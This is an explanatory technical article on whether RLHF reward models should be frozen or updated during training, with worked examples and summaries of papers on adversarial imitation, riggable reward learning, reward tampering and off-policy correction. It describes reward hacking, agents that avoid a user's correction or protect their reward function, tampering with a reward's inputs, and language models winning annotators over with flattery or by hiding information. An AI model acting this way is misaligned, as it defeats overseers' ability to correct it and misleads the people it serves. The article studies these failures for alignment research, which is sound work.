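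These results give the stationarity argument little support. NEAR matched AMP on walking and running but had larger pose errors on the other four movements, although its smoothness was closer to the expert's on four of the six. If a moving reward makes learning unreliable, AMP's results should have varied more from run to run than NEAR's. They varied less on five of the six movements, and the single fixed energy function was the least consistent of the three wherever the researchers tested it. Five runs are too few to measure these spreads precisely. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows why adversarial methods do as well as they do.

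NEAR did worst relative to AMP on the two movements with only one recording each. One recording is very little data for learning NEAR's reward, which is learned in advance and has to score every movement the policy might try, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to separate the expert's movements from the policy's current ones.

In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) argue for a reward that changes during training. They trained a simulated Unitree H1 robot to walk with GAIL, an earlier adversarial method, and checked every 10,000 steps whether the discriminator's rewards correlated with an independent measure of the robot's speed and stability. The correlation was positive at first but soon turned negative and stayed negative. They hypothesize that the discriminator saturates, becoming so confident in its classifications that its scores barely change when the robot improves slightly.

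This may be compatible with the findings on AMP, where the discriminator moved too much, because Diwan and colleagues also found that its scores varied less as training went on. The same kind of network could be erratic early and unresponsive late. The hypothesis is untested, since Albaba and colleagues did not freeze GAIL's discriminator or force it to keep changing. Even if they are right, a saturated discriminator is a poor stand-in for a frozen reward model, because it gives nearly everything the policy does the same low score, while a frozen reward model can still score good responses higher than bad ones.

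RILe adds a third network, the trainer, which learns through reinforcement learning how to set the policy's rewards and adapts them as the policy improves. RILe scored higher than GAIL on all seven robot tasks in the main test. The researchers freeze the trainer partway through the run because, when they let it keep learning, it began to overreact to small fluctuations in the policy's behaviour and penalised good movements. They write that freezing makes learning more stable but ends the adaptation.

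They also froze reward functions after training and used them to train new policies, with random noise added to the policies' actions. On a humanoid task where RILe normally scored 5,928, the new policies scored about 5,200. A reward that changed during learning can therefore still train a new policy once it is frozen. This suggests a compromise in which the reward adapts early and stays fixed afterwards.

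The comparison with RLHF is limited because the two kinds of reward change for different reasons. A discriminator has to change because the correct score for a movement depends on what the policy is doing. The quality of a summary does not depend on how many similar summaries the policy writes, so a perfect reward model would never need updating. Updates to a preference-based reward only correct errors, and they should get smaller as the reward model improves. These corrections also take more work, because people usually have to compare new outputs, while a discriminator's labels are generated automatically.

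### What a fixed reward guarantees

Theory makes a stronger case for stationarity than these experiments do. For a fixed reward $r$, the KL-penalised objective has the exact solution that Ziegler and colleagues wrote down. With a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one, it is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

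Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the objective for a single prompt $x$. Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and combining the logarithms turns it into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$ are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one optimum, $\pi^{*}$, and a policy does better the smaller this divergence is. A neural network may still fail to reach $\pi^{*}$, but $\pi^{*}$ does not change during training.

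If the reward model changes, $\pi^{*}$ usually changes too. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inverts the formula to express a reward in terms of its optimal policy. Two reward models therefore share an optimal policy only if their scores for each prompt differ by a constant, so any retraining that alters the score gaps between responses to a prompt changes $\pi^{*}$.

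This guarantee holds only if the whole scorer is fixed, including any encoder that processes its input, as *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. A frozen probe on the policy's own activations therefore does not qualify. Even when the guarantee holds, $\pi^{*}$ may not be a good policy.

### A stationary target can be the wrong one

Consider a prompt with two possible responses. An honest answer scores 1. An exploit, which is worthless to the user, scores 2 because of an error in the reward model. The reference model produces the exploit once in 1,000 responses. The exploit's one-point lead multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its probability at the optimum is

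$$\pi^{*}(\text{exploit}) = \frac{0.001\,e^{2/\beta}}{0.001\,e^{2/\beta} + 0.999\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The table shows the result for three values of $\beta$, counting the honest answer as worth 1 and the exploit as worth 0.

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the exploit's odds | Probability of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
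| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The exploit overtakes the honest answer when $\beta$ falls below about 0.145. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that trains perfectly on this frozen reward reaches the unique optimum of its objective and is still almost useless.

A high $\beta$ keeps the exploit rare, but it would also suppress a genuinely better answer that scored 2 and started out equally rare. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it applies to improvements and exploits alike.

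Correcting the reward would help much more. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the developer lowers the exploit's score from 2 to 1.5, its probability at the optimum drops from 96% to 13%. This small update moves the optimum a long way, which makes training harder, but in this case the developer would want that move.

More data does not necessarily remove the error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. If the model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the version that best fits those outputs. That version is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs, so the policy that maximises it generally earns less true reward than the best policy, even after unlimited training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further and says that keeping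 the reward model fixed makes distribution shift and reward hacking worse.

Updating the reward does not guarantee a good result either. In a version of the example with two exploits, the reward model at first gives exploit A a score of 3, exploit B a score of 2 and the honest answer a score of 1. Both exploits are worthless, each has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After each round, labellers compare the policy's most common response with an honest answer, and the developer retrains the reward model from scratch on the new comparisons alone. The new reward model gives 0 to the exploit that lost those comparisons. It has no data on the other exploit, so it overrates it as the original did.

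| Round | New comparisons before this round | Score of A | Score of B | What the policy learns to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None that include an exploit | 3 | 2 | A, more than 99.9% of the time |
| 2 | A against honest answers | 0 | 2 | B, 96% of the time |
| 3 | B against honest answers | 3 | 0 | A, more than 99.9% of the time |
| 4 | A against honest answers | 0 | 2 | B, 96% of the time |

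The policy alternates between the two exploits for as long as training continues, because each update to the reward model fixes the latest exploit and brings back the previous one. A real reward model would probably not forget so completely, particularly if the developer continued training the old version instead of training a new one from scratch.

The cycle ends if the developer keeps the old comparisons. In round 3 the reward model would then give both exploits 0, and the policy would go back to answering honestly almost every time. Experiments with iterated RLHF have found that pooling data from all rounds works best. Freezing the reward after round 1 would also end the cycle, but the policy would keep producing exploit A permanently.

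## The second case for freezing: keeping the policy from reshaping its reward

A reward model that keeps learning from the policy's outputs gives the policy some influence over its own future reward, even if no one intended this.

Suppose the policy begins to write confident answers that are wrong. Labellers can't check every fact, and they prefer these answers to hesitant correct ones 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these comparisons will score the confident wrong answers higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that difference multiplies their odds against the hesitant correct answers by about 58 at the optimum. Labellers made these comparisons only because the policy wrote those answers, so freezing the reward model beforehand would have kept the comparisons out of its training data.

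### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The complete sequence is called a history, $h$. Once the history is complete, a learning process $\rho$ gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value:

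$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

The history $h$ determines both how well the agent has done under each reward function, $R(h)$, and how much weight that function gets, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent can therefore raise its value by doing the task better or by steering the learning process towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it will learn on average, which is $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles the reward function and the history only supplies evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

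$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function earns 10 and one who adopts the doctor's earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals a settled answer. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is still unriggable, since the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, but it is influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the answer when the parents disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the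 father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

An agent may rig its learning process even when doing so lowers its reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that under the banker's reward function, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10, while under the doctor's, the figures are 0 and 1. Asking the mother is worse by 1 point under both functions. The agent asks her anyway, because her answer leads it to learn the banker's function and score 9, while the father's would lead it to learn the doctor's and score 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

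An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to get a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

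The researchers also trained agents on a version of the parent example on a 12-square grid. The agent asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and finishes by walking to either money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the true reward. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked, regardless of what the agent did.

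| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own learning process | True reward | True reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

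When both parents would say "doctor", the agent gets the most reward by never asking. Until it asks, its reward is an even mixture of the two functions, so the money is worth 5, half of 10. This is the most worrying result for a system that people expect to correct, because the agent scores higher by avoiding correction.

In the paper's analogy, someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function in an envelope. If the function was written an hour ago, nothing the agent does can change it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. A reward model frozen before policy training is like the function written an hour ago. The learning process is uninfluenceable because it gives probability 1 to the same reward function after every history.

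The frozen reward function may still be the wrong one. Suppose the parents are certain to agree, and the developer freezes the reward at the even mixture before the agent has asked either parent. The agent then goes straight to the money and gets a true reward of 4.9 on average, while an agent that asks first gets 5.2. If the answer would have been "doctor", the agent with the frozen reward gets −0.1 and the agent that asks gets 0.7.

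### Judging future plans by the current reward

An older proposal lets the reward change but removes the agent's reason to change it. The agent judges every plan by its current reward function, including plans that would alter that function. An agent currently rewarded for diamonds therefore sees no value in a plan to make rocks count as diamonds. Schmidhuber built this rule into the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard similarly proved that his idealised agent never chooses to modify its own utility function.

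Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the rule current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Let $\Theta_t$ be the parameters of the reward function at step $t$, and $S_t$ the state of the world. A standard agent at step $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent maximises the second:

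$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

In the first sum, changing $\Theta_t$ can raise the total. In the second, future parameters do not appear.

They can still matter indirectly, because they determine how the agent will act later. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its current reward function, so that its future actions keep serving that function, while an agent that plans as though its reward function would never change does not. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld in which the designers want diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent change the reward itself. The last row of the table applies their setup to a frozen reward.

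| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Changes it so that both rocks and diamonds pay | Both |
| Current-RF, planning for future changes | Avoids the user and leaves the settings alone | Rocks |
| Current-RF, ignoring future changes | Neither avoids the user nor alters the settings | Diamonds |
| Frozen reward | Cannot change it, and the user cannot either | Rocks |

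With a frozen reward, $\Theta_t$ equals $\Theta_k$ at every step, so the two sums are identical. Freezing therefore gives a standard agent the objective of a current-RF agent without changing its algorithm. But it also rules out later corrections by the user, which the agent that ignores future changes would still accept. Everitt and colleagues see freezing as a useful fallback if a reward-learning process starts to cause problems. The user can then replace that process with one that always returns the current reward function.

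Ordinary RLHF already resembles the agent that ignores future changes. The current reward model scores each response when the policy writes it, so the policy gets no credit for any effect the response later has on the reward model. An agent has an incentive to rig its reward when the reward changes within the period over which the agent adds it up, as could happen with a long-running assistant that receives feedback while it works. When a policy is scored on single responses, any influence it has on the reward is more likely to be a side effect, unless the policy can plan around its own training.

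Influence on the reward can do damage even when it is a side effect. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that RLHF may teach a language model to win over annotators by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. Freezing the reward keeps out new judgements influenced in this way, but any in the original data remain.

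Freezing the reward model also leaves other forms of tampering open. An agent with access to the computer that stores the model could edit the file, whether or not the developer has stopped training the model. An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input, for instance by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem that needs its own solutions. They also exclude errors in the reward function that a policy exploits without changing the function or its input, although these errors are the main concern with learned rewards.

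### Screening experience with the current reward

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns current-reward optimisation into a working method, MCVL. The agent observes a reward from the environment at each step, and this observed reward contains a loophole. The agent also trains a reward model to predict the observed reward. Before the main training starts, the agent receives a set of experiences that contain no hacking.

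The method treats each new experience (a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state) as a proposed change to the agent. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, the experience goes straight into the replay buffer. Otherwise the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, between 500 and 10,000 depending on the task. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other on the same buffer plus the new experience. The method then runs both policies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison. It admits the experience only if the policy that trained on it scores at least as well. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

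In one of the test environments, Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives 5 points. An agent that keeps pressing the button moves the box down. When the agent first presses it, the reward differs greatly from the prediction, which triggers a check. The copy that trains on this experience learns to press the button again. But the current reward model has not been trained on the bonus, so it scores that policy lower than the one that pushes the box up, and the method rejects the experience.

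Comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the value function favours the exploit, and by then the reward model has learned to favour it too. A longer forecast is essential because it allows the method to detect the change while the current reward model is still uncontaminated.

#### The 2ε guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be the total true reward a policy can expect, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the method's estimate of it. Let $\pi^{+}$ be the policy that trains on the new experience and $\pi^{0}$ the one that does not. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for either policy. If the method admits the experience, then $\hat{J}(\pi^{+}) \ge \hat{J}(\pi^{0})$, and so

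$$J(\pi^{+}) \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi^{+}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{J}(\pi^{0}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi^{0}) - 2\varepsilon$$

An admitted experience can therefore lower the forecast policy's true reward by at most $2\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, the method never rejects an experience that would raise that reward by more than $2\varepsilon$.

How useful this is depends on $\varepsilon$. Opryshko and colleagues show that with an exact simulation of the environment and enough test runs, $\varepsilon$ is at most

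$$\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^{n}\varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function, $n$ is the number of steps in each test run, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In most of the gridworld experiments $\gamma$ was 0.95 and $n$ was 30, so the bound is about $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 and the value function by more than 1, then $\varepsilon$ is about 1 and an admitted experience costs at most 2 points. Rewards in these tasks lie between −1 and 1, so the highest possible total is 20. If the reward model is wrong by 0.5 about even one action, the guaranteed limit rises to about 16 points, which is almost no protection.

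The researchers expect the real gap to be smaller, because both policies face the same scorer and many of its errors cancel out. But the guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses from many admitted experiences could add up. And it assumes that the scorer is already close to the true reward, which is in doubt when a policy is hacking its reward.

#### Results in seven environments

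Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs (seeds) each. They compared it with an oracle, the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. MCVL did about as well as the oracle in all seven environments, while the ordinary algorithms hacked the observed reward they were trained on.

MCVL needs initial experience that is free of reward hacking. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in a version without the exploit were enough for all ten runs to avoid hacking, but without them MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, MCVL worked only when the scorer was given a model of the environment that the bucket couldn't distort. On the robot tasks, MCVL also took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary algorithm.

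### What happened when they simply froze the reward

In MCVL, the reward model keeps learning from the experiences that pass screening. To find out how much the screening contributed, the researchers removed it and froze the reward model after the initial training. The policy and value function kept learning, but from the frozen model's scores instead of the observed reward. The researchers had to freeze the reward model because, without screening, it would have fitted the hacking bonus as it kept learning, and the agent would have ended up hacking like the ordinary algorithm.

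| Environment | Exploit | Source of clean experience | Result with a frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | A button pays 5 points but leads the agent to push the box the wrong way | Version without the exploit | Matched the oracle |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 | Version without the switch | Matched the oracle |
| Reacher | Holding a robot arm in one small area for 15 steps pays 50 | Random movements | Matched the oracle |
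| Ant | Hard impacts at speed trigger a bonus | Random movements | Matched the oracle on average; one run collapsed |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front of the body low triggers a bonus | Random movements | Matched the oracle |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away | Version where the supervisor is always present | Fell far below the oracle |
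| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato | Version without the bucket | Observed reward rose and true performance fell |

A frozen reward was therefore enough in five of the seven environments, and it required no extra forecasting. Opryshko and colleagues call this result perhaps surprising. In Reacher, for example, the reward model learned about distance and effort from the clean data but not about the hidden bonus, so holding the arm still earned the policy no extra reward.

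In Absent Supervisor, nine of the ten runs finished below the oracle's worst run. The observed reward also stayed low, so the policy was not just exploiting the unpunished shortcut. The researchers conclude that the reward model had not captured the true reward. Its training data always included a supervisor, but the supervisor was absent half the time in the full environment, so the model had to score situations missing from that data.

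MCVL started from the same reward model and did as well as the oracle. The researchers credit the screening, but MCVL's reward model also kept learning from the experiences that passed it, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

In Tomato Watering, the observed reward was well above anything the agent could have earned by actually watering tomatoes, which is a usual sign of reward hacking. Opryshko and colleagues say they cannot make the comparison between MCVL and the frozen reward fair here, because MCVL's scorer had the special model of the environment and the frozen reward had no scorer to use it. Still, the failure is what one would expect when an agent tampers with the input. A bucket that makes everything look like a watered tomato can fool a reward model that has learned to value watered tomatoes, even if the model's parameters are frozen.

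In Ant, the frozen-reward policies collected about 2.7 times as much observed reward (including the bonus) as MCVL's policies, although their average true performance still matched the oracle's. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, which predicted a total reward far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. No later feedback had corrupted this model, so the errors must have been there when the researchers froze it. Three of the ten frozen-reward runs in Ant ended below the oracle's worst run, compared with two for MCVL. In HalfCheetah, the counts were three and one. With so few runs, these differences are weak evidence that a frozen reward is less reliable.

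### When the protection works and what it costs

In these experiments, freezing worked when the reward model had learned from clean data that covered the task, and the feedback it would have received later was corrupt. In Absent Supervisor, the clean data did not cover the task. If the original data rewards the exploit, freezing preserves that reward, and screening fails too. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A reward model that had learned to reward boosts would score this behavior highly.

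The robot tasks may also make coverage look easier than it is for language models. Their true rewards depend on a few physical quantities, such as speed and effort, so a reward model can learn much from random movements. Human preferences about written answers have no such simple formula, and the experiments used no human feedback.

Freezing blocks honest corrections as well as corrupted feedback, which can hurt performance. In an MCVL experiment in the Box Moving environment, the researchers discarded every experience whose reward differed much from the prediction, without checking whether it would lead to hacking. The agent then failed to reach the best performance, because some of the surprising rewards were genuine and useful. A frozen reward model is at least as strict, since no new reward can change it. A developer could instead accept updates only from trusted labels, but someone would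 have to decide which labels to trust.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. To avoid this, the developer has to settle a great deal in advance, including what would count as a genuine answer from a parent. Freezing the reward is a simple way to prevent rigging, but the developer then has to get the reward right before training starts.

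The drawback of freezing is larger when people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate what they call "reward lock-in" with a therapy chatbot that trains on a reward model of one user's initial preferences. If the user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Using the person's latest preferences has the opposite problem. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially dislikes. If the system is rewarded according to Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 points for the first one, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and gains 100 for each one after that. Its total reward is therefore positive from the third step on. If it is rewarded according to his original preferences throughout, it doesn't show him any.

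Maximising a person's original preferences can also give a system an incentive to change that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences. Occasional retraining may not release a person from lock-in either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer first learns his preferences, the system keeps him one, and he may give the same answers when the developer asks him again.

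## How a frozen reward goes out of date, and how hidden errors are found

A frozen reward can go out of date even if people's preferences never change. The reward model still gives each response the same score, but its accuracy is an average over the responses it scores, and training changes the responses the policy produces.

Suppose the starting policy writes short answers 75% of the time and long ones 25%. When labellers compare two short answers, they pick the longer one 80% of the time because it is more complete. When they compare two long answers, they pick the shorter one 80% of the time because the extra length is padding. If we ignore pairs that mix a short answer with a long one, 90% of the remaining pairs are two short answers, so the longer answer wins 74% of these comparisons. A reward model that can only add or subtract points for being the longer of the two learns to add 1.05.

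The policy trains on this reward and begins to write long answers 75% of the time. Now 90% of the pairs consist of two long answers, and the reward model picks the labellers' preferred answer only 26% of the time, even though its parameters have not changed.

### A reward learned only from early behaviour

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model learns only from an agent's early behaviour. Normally they spread the comparisons over the whole run, so that each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number of labels. In one variant, they collected every comparison at the beginning. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

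The variant performed poorly. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. With the early comparisons alone, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this failure to the change in the agent's behaviour, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. The labels were correct, so they were not the cause. A beginner at Pong misses constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained plenty of evidence about missing and very little about scoring. Leaving out scoring was enough to make training go wrong, even if the reward model overrated nothing.

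The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. The evidence is fairly thin, with three runs per Atari game and five per robot task. They also stopped collecting labels rather than explicitly freezing the reward model's parameters, but a reward model that gets no new comparisons has nothing new to learn from.

### How much the error can grow

The distance between the old data and the new outputs limits how wrong a frozen reward can become. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures this distance with the chi-square divergence. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and $D_\pi$ the distribution that the policy now faces and produces. Then

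$$\chi^2(D_\pi\,\|\,D_{\text{train}}) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right] - 1$$

The paper splits the shift into a part from new prompts and a part from the policy's new responses. Freezing the reward removes neither part, though freezing the policy would remove the second.

Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward model's error on a response. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result, gives

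$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}\big[|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[e^2\big]}$$

Suppose an exploit makes up one in 1,000 responses in the training data. The reward model overrates it by 3.16 points and scores everything else correctly, so its root-mean-square error on the training data is only 0.1. If the policy learns to produce the exploit half the time, $1+\chi^2$ is about 250, and the inequality limits the average error to 1.58. The actual average error reaches this limit, since half the responses are overrated by 3.16 points. The error has grown almost 16-fold, although the policy's KL divergence from the training data is only about 2.8.

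### Reweighting the old comparisons

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama correct the reward model without collecting new labels. They retrain it on the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the policy's current outputs.

Let $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons of outputs from policy $\pi$. The parameters $\theta^\circ$ minimise this loss for the starting policy $\pi_1$, and the parameters $\theta^*$ minimise it for the current policy $\pi$. By definition,

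$$L^{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge L^{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

For any later policy, the frozen reward model is a statistically inconsistent estimate, because more data from the starting policy brings it closer to $\theta^\circ$ and not to $\theta^*$. In the example of short and long answers, $\theta^\circ$ is +1.05 and $\theta^*$ is −1.05. On the later policy's outputs, $\theta^\circ$ has a loss of 1.08 and $\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.57. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so by then the frozen model is worse than one with no preference. A model flexible enough to treat short and long answers differently would avoid the problem, given enough data on both.

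The correction, called importance weighting, multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair:

$$L^{\pi}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[w\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

In the example, the policy has become three times as likely to write each long answer and one third as likely to write each short one. A pair of long answers therefore gets a weight of 9, and a pair of short answers a weight of 1/9.

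| Comparisons | Number | Longer answer wins | Weight | Weighted number | Longer answer wins, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 900 | 720 | 1/9 | 100 | 80 |
| Two long answers | 100 | 20 | 9 | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | | 1,000 | 260 |

The longer answer now wins 26% of the weighted comparisons, so the retrained model subtracts 1.05 points for length where it used to add them. The reweighting required no new labels, but 100 comparisons now carry 90% of the weight, so by a standard formula the 1,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 123 equally weighted ones.

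Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate approaches $\theta^*$'s loss as the number of comparisons grows. But their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, so if that weight is ten times as high, it takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. Weighting also cannot make up for missing comparisons. In the language experiments, the starting model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses. An exploit that it writes once in 10 million responses would probably appear in none of them, and the retrained reward model would have no more information about it than the original did.

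#### What the correction achieved

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the researchers trained in stages and froze the reward within each one. They first tried this on a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. When they kept the first reward model frozen throughout, its accuracy on the policy's actions fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. When they switched to a newly reweighted model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

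For language models, they used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the comparisons and judge the results. They corrected the reward after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Task and starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Frozen reward | Reward corrected once | Reward corrected twice |
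|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The corrected reward did better in every row, though only the first row averages several runs (three). The gains on chat were small. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge on the summarisation task, the win rate was 57.0% with a frozen reward and 70.4% with two corrections. But updating the reward was not enough by itself. RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs with synthetic labels, did worse than the frozen reward in three of the four settings where it was tested.

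It is less clear that the weighting produced the gains. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 in all the language experiments to keep them from varying too much, so a pair that should count a million times as much as another counts only 1.4% more. At each stage, the method also resets the value function and updates the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy. In a test with a single run of each version, PPO with a frozen reward had a win rate of 59.6%. Updating the reference model raised this to 67.5% with the reward still frozen, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore required no change to the reward. The remaining four points are not much more than the variation between runs, and the test did not include a version that retrained the reward model with equal weights.

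The toy problem, where the researchers used the full weights, is better evidence for the theory than the language experiments, which mainly show that the method works as a whole. The language experiments also partly support the argument for a stationary target, because correcting the reward less often worked better. The researchers suspect this is because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

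### Why the usual measurements do not reveal the problem

A developer who trains on a learned reward can easily monitor the policy's average score and the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the reward is frozen, neither measurement can show that it has gone out of date.

The frozen model produces the average score, so if it overrates long answers, the score rises as answers get longer, just as it would if they were getting better. The held-out accuracy can't change, because the parameters and the test comparisons both stay the same. In the example, it is 74% both before and after training, while the accuracy on the policy's current outputs falls to 26%.

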